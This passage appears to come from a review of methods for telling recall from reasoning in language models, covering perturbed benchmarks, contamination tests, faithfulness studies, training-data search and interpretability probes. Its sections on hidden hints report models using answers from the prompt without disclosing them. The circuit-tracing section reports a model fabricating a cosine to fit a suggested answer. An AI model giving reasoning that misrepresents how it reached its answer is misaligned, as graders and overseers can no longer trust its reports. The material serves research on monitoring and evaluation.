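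Singh and colleagues also rewrote the stories around the numbers, such as by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, while keeping the calculation and the answer the same. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on rewritten GSM8K problems and 8.3 points on rewritten GSM-Symbolic ones. A stored answer would still have been correct, so either the models relied on familiar wording to find the method, or the rewriting made some problems harder.

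The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models from early 2026 on problems from AIME, an American competition, altered by 13 transformations. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Claude 4.6 Opus 52%. Claude's loss probably reflects trouble reading scrambled problems more than reliance on memorised answers. As Golsefid notes, the transformations include ciphers and reversed text, and all the models coped fairly well with changes of wording. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also reports that frontier models still lose accuracy on competition problems altered by renaming variables, changing the setting or adding distracting information.

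Recall is clearest when a model responds to an altered question with the answer to the original. While checking their rewritten problems, Singh and colleagues found some whose numbers had changed, so the recorded answer looked wrong to human reviewers. Models sometimes gave the recorded answer anyway, and they are unlikely to have calculated it from the new numbers.

### A condition that needs a new method

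Changing only the numbers leaves the method intact, so a model that has stored a general method will pass. The tester can catch this by changing a condition. Suppose the cook may peel the next batch while one is in the pan. The first 30 shrimps take 5 minutes to peel, and the three batches then cook one after another for a total of 30 minutes, so the answer is 35. The numbers are the same as before, and a model that answers 45 has probably applied the old method even though it no longer fits. MATH-Perturb, a 2025 successor to GSM-Symbolic, uses competition problems to compare simple changes with harder ones.

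An extreme alteration makes the question unanswerable. Golsefid expanded the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models, the strongest of which was o4-mini. The models reliably objected when essential information was missing, but when the premise was impossible, all four tended to calculate an answer anyway. This suggests that they follow a stored routine whether or not it applies. Training that rewards giving an answer might also explain the result, so a tester would need to compare these failures with how the models handle impossible questions that do not resemble any known problem.

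### Knights and knaves

In most of these tests, nobody knows exactly what the model had seen. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, removed this uncertainty by putting knights and knaves puzzles into the training data. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which.

Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight and his statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight. So Ann is the knight and Ben the knave. Now suppose Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knight". If Ben were a knave, Ann would be a knight and Ben would have told the truth, which knaves never do. So Ben is the knight and Ann the knave. Changing one phrase reverses the solution, so a model that repeats the old one will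 get both people wrong.

Xie and colleagues wrote a program that makes such changes and works out the new solutions. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight people, usually 1,000 at a time, and measured recall with a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × share of solved puzzles that fail after a small change

If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles but fails the altered versions of 360 of those 900, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. This is the share of all the puzzles that the model solved only in their original form, 360/1,000.

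The score is easy to misread on its own. A model that solves 400 puzzles but fails 360 of them after a change also gets 0.36, though it is far worse at the task. A low score may mean that the model reasons well or that it solves hardly anything, so Xie and colleagues advise checking the accuracy too. A model that makes occasional mistakes also gets a positive score, even if it has memorised nothing. If it solves any puzzle, old or new, with 90% reliability, it will score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it must solve three changed versions of each puzzle, the score rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 0.24.

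To separate recall from carelessness, one can calculate the same score on puzzles the model has never seen, where stored solutions cannot contribute. Xie and colleagues did this and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles, so carelessness was not the whole explanation. The score was about 50% on training puzzles with eight people. Changing the logic produced higher scores than changing the wording, as one would expect if the models could still recall stored solutions after a puzzle was reworded.

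The researchers also found that models that memorised puzzles got better at solving new ones. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no working, it solved 52% of unseen ones, up from almost none. About 10²⁴ such puzzles exist, so the model can't have reached that result by storing answers. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes too.

The share of solved training puzzles that models failed after a change also fell during training, even as the memorisation score rose. For example, suppose a model at first solves 20% of the puzzles and fails 90% of those when they are changed. Its score is 0.18. Later it solves all the puzzles but fails half of them when they are changed, so its score is 0.50. It has memorised more, but it can now solve half the puzzles in both forms, up from 2%.

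These are 2024 results on small models, but they are a good reason not to sort models into reciters and reasoners. A high score on training puzzles shows that a model stored many solutions, but the model may still be able to solve new ones.

When one of the changes made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models apparently recalled the usual convention that knights tell the truth, rather than the solution to a particular puzzle.

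### "None of the other answers"

In a multiple-choice test, the tester can keep the question and change the options. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", making that the correct choice. A model that merely associates the question with a stored answer will not find that answer among the options and has to reject the others to choose correctly.

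They gave the altered test to 16 models, using 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark, and 950 from university entrance-level exams that had never been public. The table shows the English results for six models, with each drop in accuracy given as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Model | MMLU: original | Altered | Fall | Private exams: original | Altered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
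| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% | 60% | 54% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% | 92% | 77% | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 28% | 52% | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% | 85% | 69% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% | 87% | 53% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% | 72% | 14% | 81% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. Sánchez Salido and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on recall, but memorised test questions are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

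No model had seen the private exams, yet the models lost half their accuracy on them. The seven-point difference between the two averages better indicates the effect of contamination, although the exams also differ in other ways.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is also well below the roughly 25% it would get by guessing among four options, so ignorance alone can't explain it. The model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in real tests but seldom correct, so a model could easily learn to avoid it. A tester could measure this habit by replacing a wrong option with the phrase and counting how often the model picks it.

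Llama-2-7B-Chat has one of the smallest falls on MMLU because its starting score of 29% is barely better than guessing. In a later summary, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) report that models trained specifically for reasoning fell much less than others, and that a model's size was a poor predictor of how far its score fell. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

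### Invented people and places

A model that answers questions about a document may draw on what it already knows about the subject. To measure how much this helps, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document, replacing the people, places, numbers and dates. Hand-written rules kept each version coherent. For example, the injured and the dead still added up to the total casualties. An AI system drafted the material, and 15 people checked it over about 200 hours. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction.

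All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, accuracy fell by between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and every fall was statistically significant. Over the whole benchmark, which also includes simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which made its error rate nearly 1.8 times as high (7.7% instead of 4.3%).

Tighidet and colleagues then checked whether the models' wrong answers matched real-world facts. If a model had recalled the Apollo programme instead of using the document, its answer about the fictitious programme should be true of Apollo. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures on reasoning questions, so although familiarity evidently helps, it seldom does so by supplying the answer directly.

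Some of the fall in accuracy may have little to do with reasoning, because accuracy also fell on questions whose answers appear word for word in the document. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on these questions and 8.0 on reasoning questions, so unfamiliar names and numbers may have made the document harder to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.1 points on these questions but 7.8 on reasoning questions, so reasoning could account for more of its fall.

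### Changed laws of nature

Recalling a famous formula can look like discovering it from data. NewtonBench, an earlier test, addressed this by altering the formula, for example by making gravity weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used less familiar laws from current research to create 118 problems in six disciplines. For each problem, they built a simulated world that follows a published law with new terms added. The model starts without data, chooses which experiments to run and proposes an equation. It scores 0.5 for finding only the published form and 1 for the complete altered law.

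They also measured recall directly. Before showing a model any data, they gave it only the names of the variables and asked for the published formula five times. At least three matching answers counted as recall. Eleven of the formulas were recalled by all 14 models, and 46 were recalled by none.

| Published formula | Attempts that found at least the published form | Attempts that found the complete altered law |
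|---|---|---|
| Recalled by every model | 92% | 12–13% |
| Recalled by no model | 61% | 12–13% |

Recall helped models find the published part of the law but made almost no difference to whether they found the rest. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form and none found the added structure. GPT-6 did best overall. It found the complete law in 42% of the problems, and in 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall, so recall can't account for much of its success.

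AI judges decided whether each proposed equation matched the structure of the altered law and whether it matched the published formula, which would suggest recall. To check the judges, Huang and colleagues had five experts label a sample of 135 items for each. Agreement (kappa) between the judges and the experts' majority labels was 0.84 for structure and 0.77 for recall, within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

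### Cutting off the reasoning

A capable model may have memorised a question and also be able to work out the altered version, in which case its accuracy will not fall. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by making the model give its final answer immediately, without any reasoning text, both to the original questions and to versions with new numbers and wording. A model that cannot write out its reasoning should do better on the originals only if it has stored something about them.

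One original question concerns a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages. The altered version has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so each notebook has 270 pages. Lan and colleagues tested two small mathematics models whose developers had confirmed training them on problems from the MATH benchmark. Their control was GSM1K, which came out after both models had finished training.

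| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy with new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 37.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K (unseen) | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K (unseen) | 23.3% | 22.2% |

The gap was 17 or 18 points on the problems the models had trained on and close to zero on the unseen ones. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did equally well on the original and altered questions, so the new numbers had not made the problems harder. Rewording the originals without changing their numbers left much of the gap in place, so the test can also detect contamination by paraphrased questions.

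Lan and colleagues convert the gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. They first calculate p, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had no stored advantage. For p below about 0.37, the strongest evidence for contamination that p can support is

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

and the confidence is B / (B + 1). When p is 0.05, B is about 2.5 and the confidence 0.71. When p is 0.001, they are about 53 and 0.98. The result is an upper limit, and it assumes even odds before the test, so 0.71 does not mean a 71% chance that the model is contaminated.

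The method works best on models that a tester can run directly, because the tester can write the opening of the answer and leave the model to fill in the number. With a hosted model, the tester has to ask the model to answer without reasoning, and it may not comply. Lan and colleagues expect such requests to become less effective as developers train models to reason step by step. The test result also applies to a whole benchmark, so it cannot show whether the model recalled the particular answer being graded.

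### Falls that have nothing to do with recall

Two versions of a question can have the same logic but differ in difficulty, and overlooking this is the most common mistake in reading these tests. Singh and colleagues found that many models could work out what someone had bought if $11 of $1,100 was left over, but went wrong more often if the problem gave the remainder as 1%, which adds a step. Mondorf and colleagues searched each template for the versions that were hardest for a model. Accuracy fell up to five times as far on these as on randomly chosen versions, although the logic was identical. They tested models from about 2024, but the warning applies to any altered test whose author kept versions because models failed them.

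The rewritten GSM8K problems have a mild form of this bias. Singh and colleagues wanted a demanding test, so they filtered out many of the versions that all three reference models solved. Under the strictest filter, the average fall on their combined tests reached about 28%, partly because the filter selected hard questions.

Models can also lose accuracy because something distracts them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage to 60 graduate economics problems and gave both versions to 38 models. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average, and models that reason by default were no better at resisting the distraction. The original problems had never been public, so memorisation cannot explain the fall. A similar fall on a famous benchmark, such as the one caused by the extra clause in GSM-Symbolic, is therefore weak evidence that the models had memorised the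 benchmark.

Small samples make the results harder to interpret. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly. Scores fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models, which they interpreted as reliance on familiar wording. But they had only about 17 questions per subject, and GPT-4o improved by 8.9 points on a plainer paraphrase, which memorisation can't explain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing. That is implausibly low for such a capable model, and suggests that the researchers collected or read its answers incorrectly.

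### Surviving a change without reasoning

Conversely, a model that still answers correctly after a question is changed may have neither reasoned nor memorised the question. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis studied tests of language inference, in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When they deleted every noun, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on the well-known MNLI test. In earlier experiments, human readers had found many such items difficult or impossible to judge.

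The models may have seen MNLI in training and recognised the damaged items, or they may have relied on shortcuts in the test. Its writers often used words such as "not" and "never" in contradictions, so a model can guess the label from those words alone, even after the nouns are deleted.

To decide between the two, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from recent Wikipedia text that no model could have seen. Some followed MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested. Memorisation can't explain a pattern on new items. The researchers also checked whether models coped better with items whose text appeared in public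 training data, and found no link.

There are only a few new items, and a single volunteer checked most of them. The hosted models did not clearly show the shortcut pattern on MNLI itself, so memorisation may still play some part there. But the result shows that an altered-question test can measure a weakness in the original questions instead of recall.

### Controls

The most useful control is to make the same change to questions the model cannot have seen. If accuracy falls by 15 points on famous questions and by 10 on new ones, the change itself can account for 10 points, and only the other 5 need to be explained by exposure. The private exams and GSM1K both served this purpose. Singh and colleagues offer a rougher version. Their rewriting lowered models' scores by about 5% on a benchmark from 2022 but did not lower them on one from November 2025. This fits the idea that models know older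 tests better, although the benchmarks also differ in subject.

Testers can also check separately whether the altered questions are harder. Lan and colleagues did this by letting the models reason in full. Testers can also give both versions to people who know the subject, with each person seeing only one version of any question. If students lose 8 points on the altered test and a model loses 9, the model's drop is not evidence of a problem specific to models. Experts should also solve every altered question, because a change can easily make a question ambiguous or the recorded answer wrong.

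The analysis should compare each question with its own altered version. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs as follows.

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 22 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 20 |

Accuracy falls from 86% to 79%, or 7 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of about −0.4 to 14.4 points, which includes zero. But 170 pairs have the same result in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the other 30. An analysis that uses the pairing gives an interval of about 1.7 to 12.3 points. If several questions share a document, the tester also has to treat them as a group, as Tighidet and colleagues did, because one confusing document could affect all of them.

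After a clear fall in the score, an expert can read and sort the model's wrong answers to the altered versions of the 22 questions it solved only in their original form. A model that gives the old number or follows the old method is probably recalling the original solution, while one that sets up the new problem correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake probably isn't.

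## Tracing where an answer came from

Even if a model solves every altered version of a question, a grader still won't know whether the written steps led to a particular answer. In the decorated-number example, the model had settled on 2,500 before it wrote a sound argument about 25 pairs. To check for this, an investigator can study the reasoning text (the steps a model writes before its final answer), the training data, or the inside of the model. Graders rarely have access to the last two.

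### What readers can tell from the reasoning text

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences a model relied on when it wrote a later one. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each solved 15 school word problems. The researchers then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the later sentence, with everything else unchanged. The models always picked the most probable token, so random variation could not cause a difference. An AI judge rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, and the researchers kept only the clear cases at either end of the scale.

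Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, and readers had to pick the only one whose removal changed the later sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the changed sentence would begin. Readers averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. The best scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than the others, and neither did people who took longer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

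The readers scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. The second figure is worse than guessing, so the cues people normally use to follow an argument must have led them to the wrong sentence.

| Problem | Later sentence | How it began after the removal | Most popular choice | Sentence that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 16 glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | "Therefore, the total cost should be" | The calculation of the discounted price | "Okay, let's see." |
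| Profit on a house | "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | "Wait, 150% of the original value" | An earlier remark that a 100% increase doubles the value | A restatement of the 150% increase |
| Counting sheep | Charleston has 4 times Seattle's 20 | A plan to find Charleston's total and then Toulouse's | Charleston has four times as many as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." |
| Dance classes | "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25" | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same sentence |

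In the dance problem, the removal only made the model multiply by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4. In the sheep problem, it changed the model's plan for the next step. In the glasses problem, the model had already reached $64, and removing "Okay, let's see" made it move to a conclusion instead of checking. None of these changes has to affect the final answer, and the models originally solved all 15 problems correctly.

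The test can also miss sentences that matter. In a problem about running sprints, one option restated that each sprint is 60 metres, and the later sentence repeated this fact. Deleting the restatement had no effect, probably because the model could still read the distance in the question. The same can happen with any fact that appears twice, since deleting one copy leaves the other. Always choosing the most probable token can also exaggerate an effect. If a model has a 51% chance of checking its work and a 49% chance of concluding, almost any small edit could change which one it does.

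So the 29% result shows that people cannot predict how a model's wording responds to small deletions. It is weaker evidence about whether the answer depended on the argument, which is what a grader most wants to know. Levy and colleagues argue that readers should investigate reasoning texts rather than take them at face value, and that advice is sound even if the test was harsh.

### Which steps changed the answer

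Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step on the final answer. They stopped a model after a step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in this percentage:

importance of a step = chance of the same answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry solution, a small open model twice wondered whether it had made an error, in sentences that look equally routine. One made no difference to its chance of reaching the answer. The other led it to find a wrong sign in a point's position, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

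Steps with a clear effect were rare, about 1.8% of the total in one set of solutions. Du and colleagues asked AI judges, not people, to find them from the text. The best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the model's final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. This limits their use for detecting recall, because the answers suspected of being recalled are the correct ones.

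The method also shows how often a model is already likely to answer correctly before it writes anything. With extended reasoning off, the smallest model's chance of reaching the correct answer started above 50% and stayed there in 24% of its responses. With extended reasoning on, the share was 61%. Du and colleagues interpret the additional responses as cases where the model had effectively solved the problem before the response began.

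That interpretation goes a little too far, for a reason they explain themselves. A model that can reliably evaluate a long logical expression will get it right from any starting point, so no step raises its chance of success, even though it may still need to write out every step. A chance that starts high and stays high could therefore mean either that the model memorised the answer or that it can reliably work the problem out.

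A planted cue makes interpretation easier. Du and colleagues gave the same small model 100 moral dilemmas and suggested a verdict that most people had rejected. The model gave that verdict 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the suggestion. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly affected the verdict fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, although the model still wrote out its reasoning.

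This method takes too much computation for routine grading. Testing one answer with 300 reasoning steps would take 15,000 continuations. The method also requires a model that can resume from an edited or shortened text, which commercial providers often prevent.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Experimenters can simulate a recalled answer by putting a hint in the prompt. They then know that the model had the answer before it began to reason, and can check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on the next question too, and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the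 pattern pointed to a wrong answer.

Models trained to reason at length do this as well. Chen and colleagues tested such models with six kinds of hint in 2025. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that when the models used a hint, they disclosed it well under 20% of the time. Further training based on whether answers were correct improved disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

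Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, put the correct answer directly in the prompt. Ten models then solved an average of 84.75% of a set of tricky Chinese problems, up from 28.17% without the answer. On average, they cited the answer they had received in only 19.75% of their responses, with a range from 7% for QwQ-32B to 40% for a version of Grok 3 Mini. The answer turned at least 56.6% of the responses from wrong to right, so even if every citation came from this group, about 37% of all responses benefited from the answer without mentioning it.

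Wu and colleagues also gave five of the models a complete line of reasoning with the answer masked. They concluded that models depend much more on stored answers than on stored patterns of reasoning. But the answer in this experiment came from the prompt, not from memory, and copying it is easier than using an incomplete argument. The masked reasoning alone also about doubled the five models' accuracy, from 28.6% with no help to 57.9%.

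Instead of an answer, Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning text. They counted the model as faithful on a question if it met three conditions:

- Its ordinary response is consistent, so the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the text explains the change of mind.
- Its response to the planted argument is consistent in the same sense.
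- The planted argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases, most often in mathematics and code, and accuracy did not predict which models were faithful. A model also fails the last condition if it openly corrects the planted error, as the one that recounts its 24 pairs does. However, Han and colleagues report that most failures came from inconsistency, such as following the flawed argument to its conclusion and then giving a different answer without explanation. A grader can sometimes catch this by comparing the end of the reasoning text with the answer.

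Newer models still have this problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggested its reasoning text was less faithful in some scenarios than that of a model from the previous generation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that a model's rate of disclosure depends on where and how a cue appears, so no single rate applies to a given model.

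The studies reviewed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* indicate that models rely more on their written steps when a problem requires more computation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also argues that difficulty affects whether the written steps contribute to the answer. This link with difficulty and the theoretical limit on computation per token are both reasons to trust the written steps more on a long problem than on a short or famous one.

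A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025), a follow-up by Levy's group, describes how models can learn to write irrelevant reasoning text and still give accurate answers. The model may be using the text to store information that it reads back later, in which case the ordinary English meaning is a poor guide to what is stored. Errors in the text can also mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports mathematics solutions with a wrong intermediate step and a correct answer, which the model had reached using memorised knowledge. An unexplained recovery from an error is one of the few signs of recall that an expert can see in the text.

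### Searching the training data

If the wording of an answer appears in the training data, the model may have recalled it. Most developers don't publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released a search tool called OLMoTrace. The tool looks for stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training text. An index of the text, sorted somewhat like a dictionary, lets it do this in seconds. Short or common phrases would match millions of documents, so the tool keeps the longest and most unusual stretches and shows the user the documents that contain them.

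OLMoTrace warns users not to treat a match as the cause of a response. If a model writes "10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040" while counting arrangements, that string must appear in many textbooks and web pages, but the model could also have multiplied the numbers. A three-sentence match that includes oddly chosen variable names would be far more convincing evidence of recall, as with the labels that First Proof's systems shared with a published paper.

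The absence of a match is even weaker evidence of where an answer came from. If a model changes every tenth word of a memorised passage, no match will be longer than nine words, though anyone who knew the original would recognise it. Translation or a change of notation also prevents long matches. In the decorated-number example, the model had memorised "2,500" and composed the argument, and the search would find the number everywhere but would not find the argument. A search for similar meaning would find some paraphrases, but for a standard proof it would also find hundreds of documents containing much the same argument, and the investigator could not tell which of them had contributed to the answer.

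### Estimating which documents had an influence

Another approach is to estimate how a document affected the model, whatever its wording. Ideally, a researcher would train the model again without the document and see whether the answer changed. This would cost a fortune for each document, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function. It estimates how much more or less probable an answer would become if the document had counted slightly more in training:

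influence ≈ gᵀ(answer) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g(document) is the direction in which the document pushes the model's adjustable numbers, and g(answer) describes how the answer's log-probability changes as those numbers change. H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training limits each change. Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, and a document pushes the first up by 0.2 and the second up by 0.1. If the answer's log-probability rises by 3 per unit of the first number and falls by 1 per unit of the second, the influence without the correction is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.5. Real models have billions of these numbers, and researchers have to approximate the correction.

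Ruis and colleagues used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated how much each of five million training documents influenced two Cohere models' answers to 80 questions, half of them factual and half simple mathematics. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. The answers to the mathematics questions hardly ever appeared in their most influential documents. Questions that needed the same method, such as finding the slope of a line, tended to share influential documents even when the numbers differed. Many of these documents showed the method as a formula or code.

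Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedures learned from many examples rather than retrieving answers. Their finding is probably the best evidence from training data that recall and reasoning differ. It suggests that the in-between case described earlier, in which a model has stored the n² rule and substitutes 50, may be typical. The questions were easy and the models were small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to an olympiad problem whose full solution is online.

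Paraphrase weakens influence estimates, though less than it weakens text search. If 500 web pages explain the same solution in different words, removing any one would make almost no difference, so each has little influence even if the model is reciting what they have in common. The five million documents were also a small sample of the training data, so they may not have included the page that mattered.

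When a commercial model's training text is closed, a grader cannot search it or calculate how parts of it influenced an answer, and usually does not know what it contains. Only the developer could run these checks.

### A direction for reasoning inside the model

While a language model processes a question, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these lists that separates reasoning from recall. GPT-4o rated exam questions from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning. The researchers also used school mathematics as examples of reasoning and factual trivia as examples of memory. They recorded the list at the end of each question, just before the model began to answer, and subtracted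 one average from the other:

reasoning direction = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

With lists of only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) and (−1, 1). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two groups. A new question that produces (2, 5) would fall on the reasoning side because its first number is positive.

One such direction separated the two groups in each of four small open models, across subjects and languages. The order of questions along it closely matched their order by GPT-4o's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B (1 would be the same order). Some of this agreement is circular, because those ratings had helped to define the groups. Programming questions, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary, which is more independent evidence. Hong and colleagues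 also found that pushing a model's internal state along the direction while it answered could improve its reasoning.

This direction classifies questions, but a grader trying to detect recall needs to classify answers. It is measured before the model has written a word. All the school mathematics counted as reasoning, including any problem whose answer the models had memorised. The recited proof about odd numbers would probably register as reasoning too, because the question looks like mathematics. A fairer test would use models like those Xie and colleagues trained on knights and knaves puzzles, where the researchers know which solutions the model has seen. The test would check whether the direction distinguishes those puzzles from new ones.

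### Detecting an answer the model already had

A detector for individual answers needs examples whose origin is known, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a way to build them. The experimenter picks questions that a model gets wrong, adds "I think the answer is" with the correct answer, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint. The hint must have caused the switch in these cases, although the written reasoning looks ordinary. Researchers can then train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers, to tell these responses from ones in which the model solved the problem unaided.

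Probes of this sort can outperform readers of the text, at least when the reader is an AI system. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises a study in which probes applied after a model had finished its reasoning text predicted whether it had used a hint more accurately than an AI monitor that had read the whole text. The numbers inside the model evidently contained information that the text did not. But a probe trained on hints is trained to detect the use of an answer from the prompt. An answer recalled from training may look different inside the model, so the probe may not detect it.

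In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted misleading cues into models' reasoning and also corrupted the answers that the models would retrieve from memory. If the correct answer is A, the cue points to B and the corrupted memory holds C, then a model that answers B has followed its written reasoning, and one that answers C has relied on its memory regardless of what the reasoning supported.

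Wang and colleagues found that models use recall and reasoning at the same time. Which one dominates depends on the subject, the model's size and how its developers fine-tuned it. A stored answer and the written steps can therefore both make the same final answer more likely. They also warn that training can reward retrieval when developers mean to reward reasoning. Their remedy, FARL, suppresses the relevant memories during reinforcement learning.

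### How a model adds, and how it explains adding

Researchers can sometimes follow a model's computation in detail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and drew a graph of which internal features activated which others. They then suppressed some features in the original model to check that the output changed as they expected from the graph.

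The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out the last digit from a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

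That explanation is a sound derivation of 95, and a grader would be right to give it full marks for soundness, but it doesn't describe how the model got the answer. The explanation probably came from the many texts in which people explain addition, so the model recalled the explanation and computed the answer, the reverse of the decorated number. The computation also relied on a memorised fact about last digits, as a person's does.

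The same study found a model working backwards from a suggested answer. The prompt asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, so it chose 0.8 because 5 × 0.8 is 4. It then presented the multiplication as if it had led to the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* cites this kind of case as a fabrication that is visible in the graph but not in the text. An expert with a calculator could reject the false cosine, but would have found nothing false if the suggested answer had been correct.

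Circuit tracing is still far from practical for grading. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take an expert hours. The graph also describes an approximation of the model, so it may leave out part of the model's computation.

By September 2026, Anthropic was using this kind of internal evidence to support a claim about a scientific discovery. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wrote that Claude had noticed unusual repeats by examining DNA sequences directly. They attributed this to specific signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. If so, the model can detect such repeats without anyone pointing them out. A dispute soon arose over whether this was enough to explain the discovery.

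### The enzyme dispute

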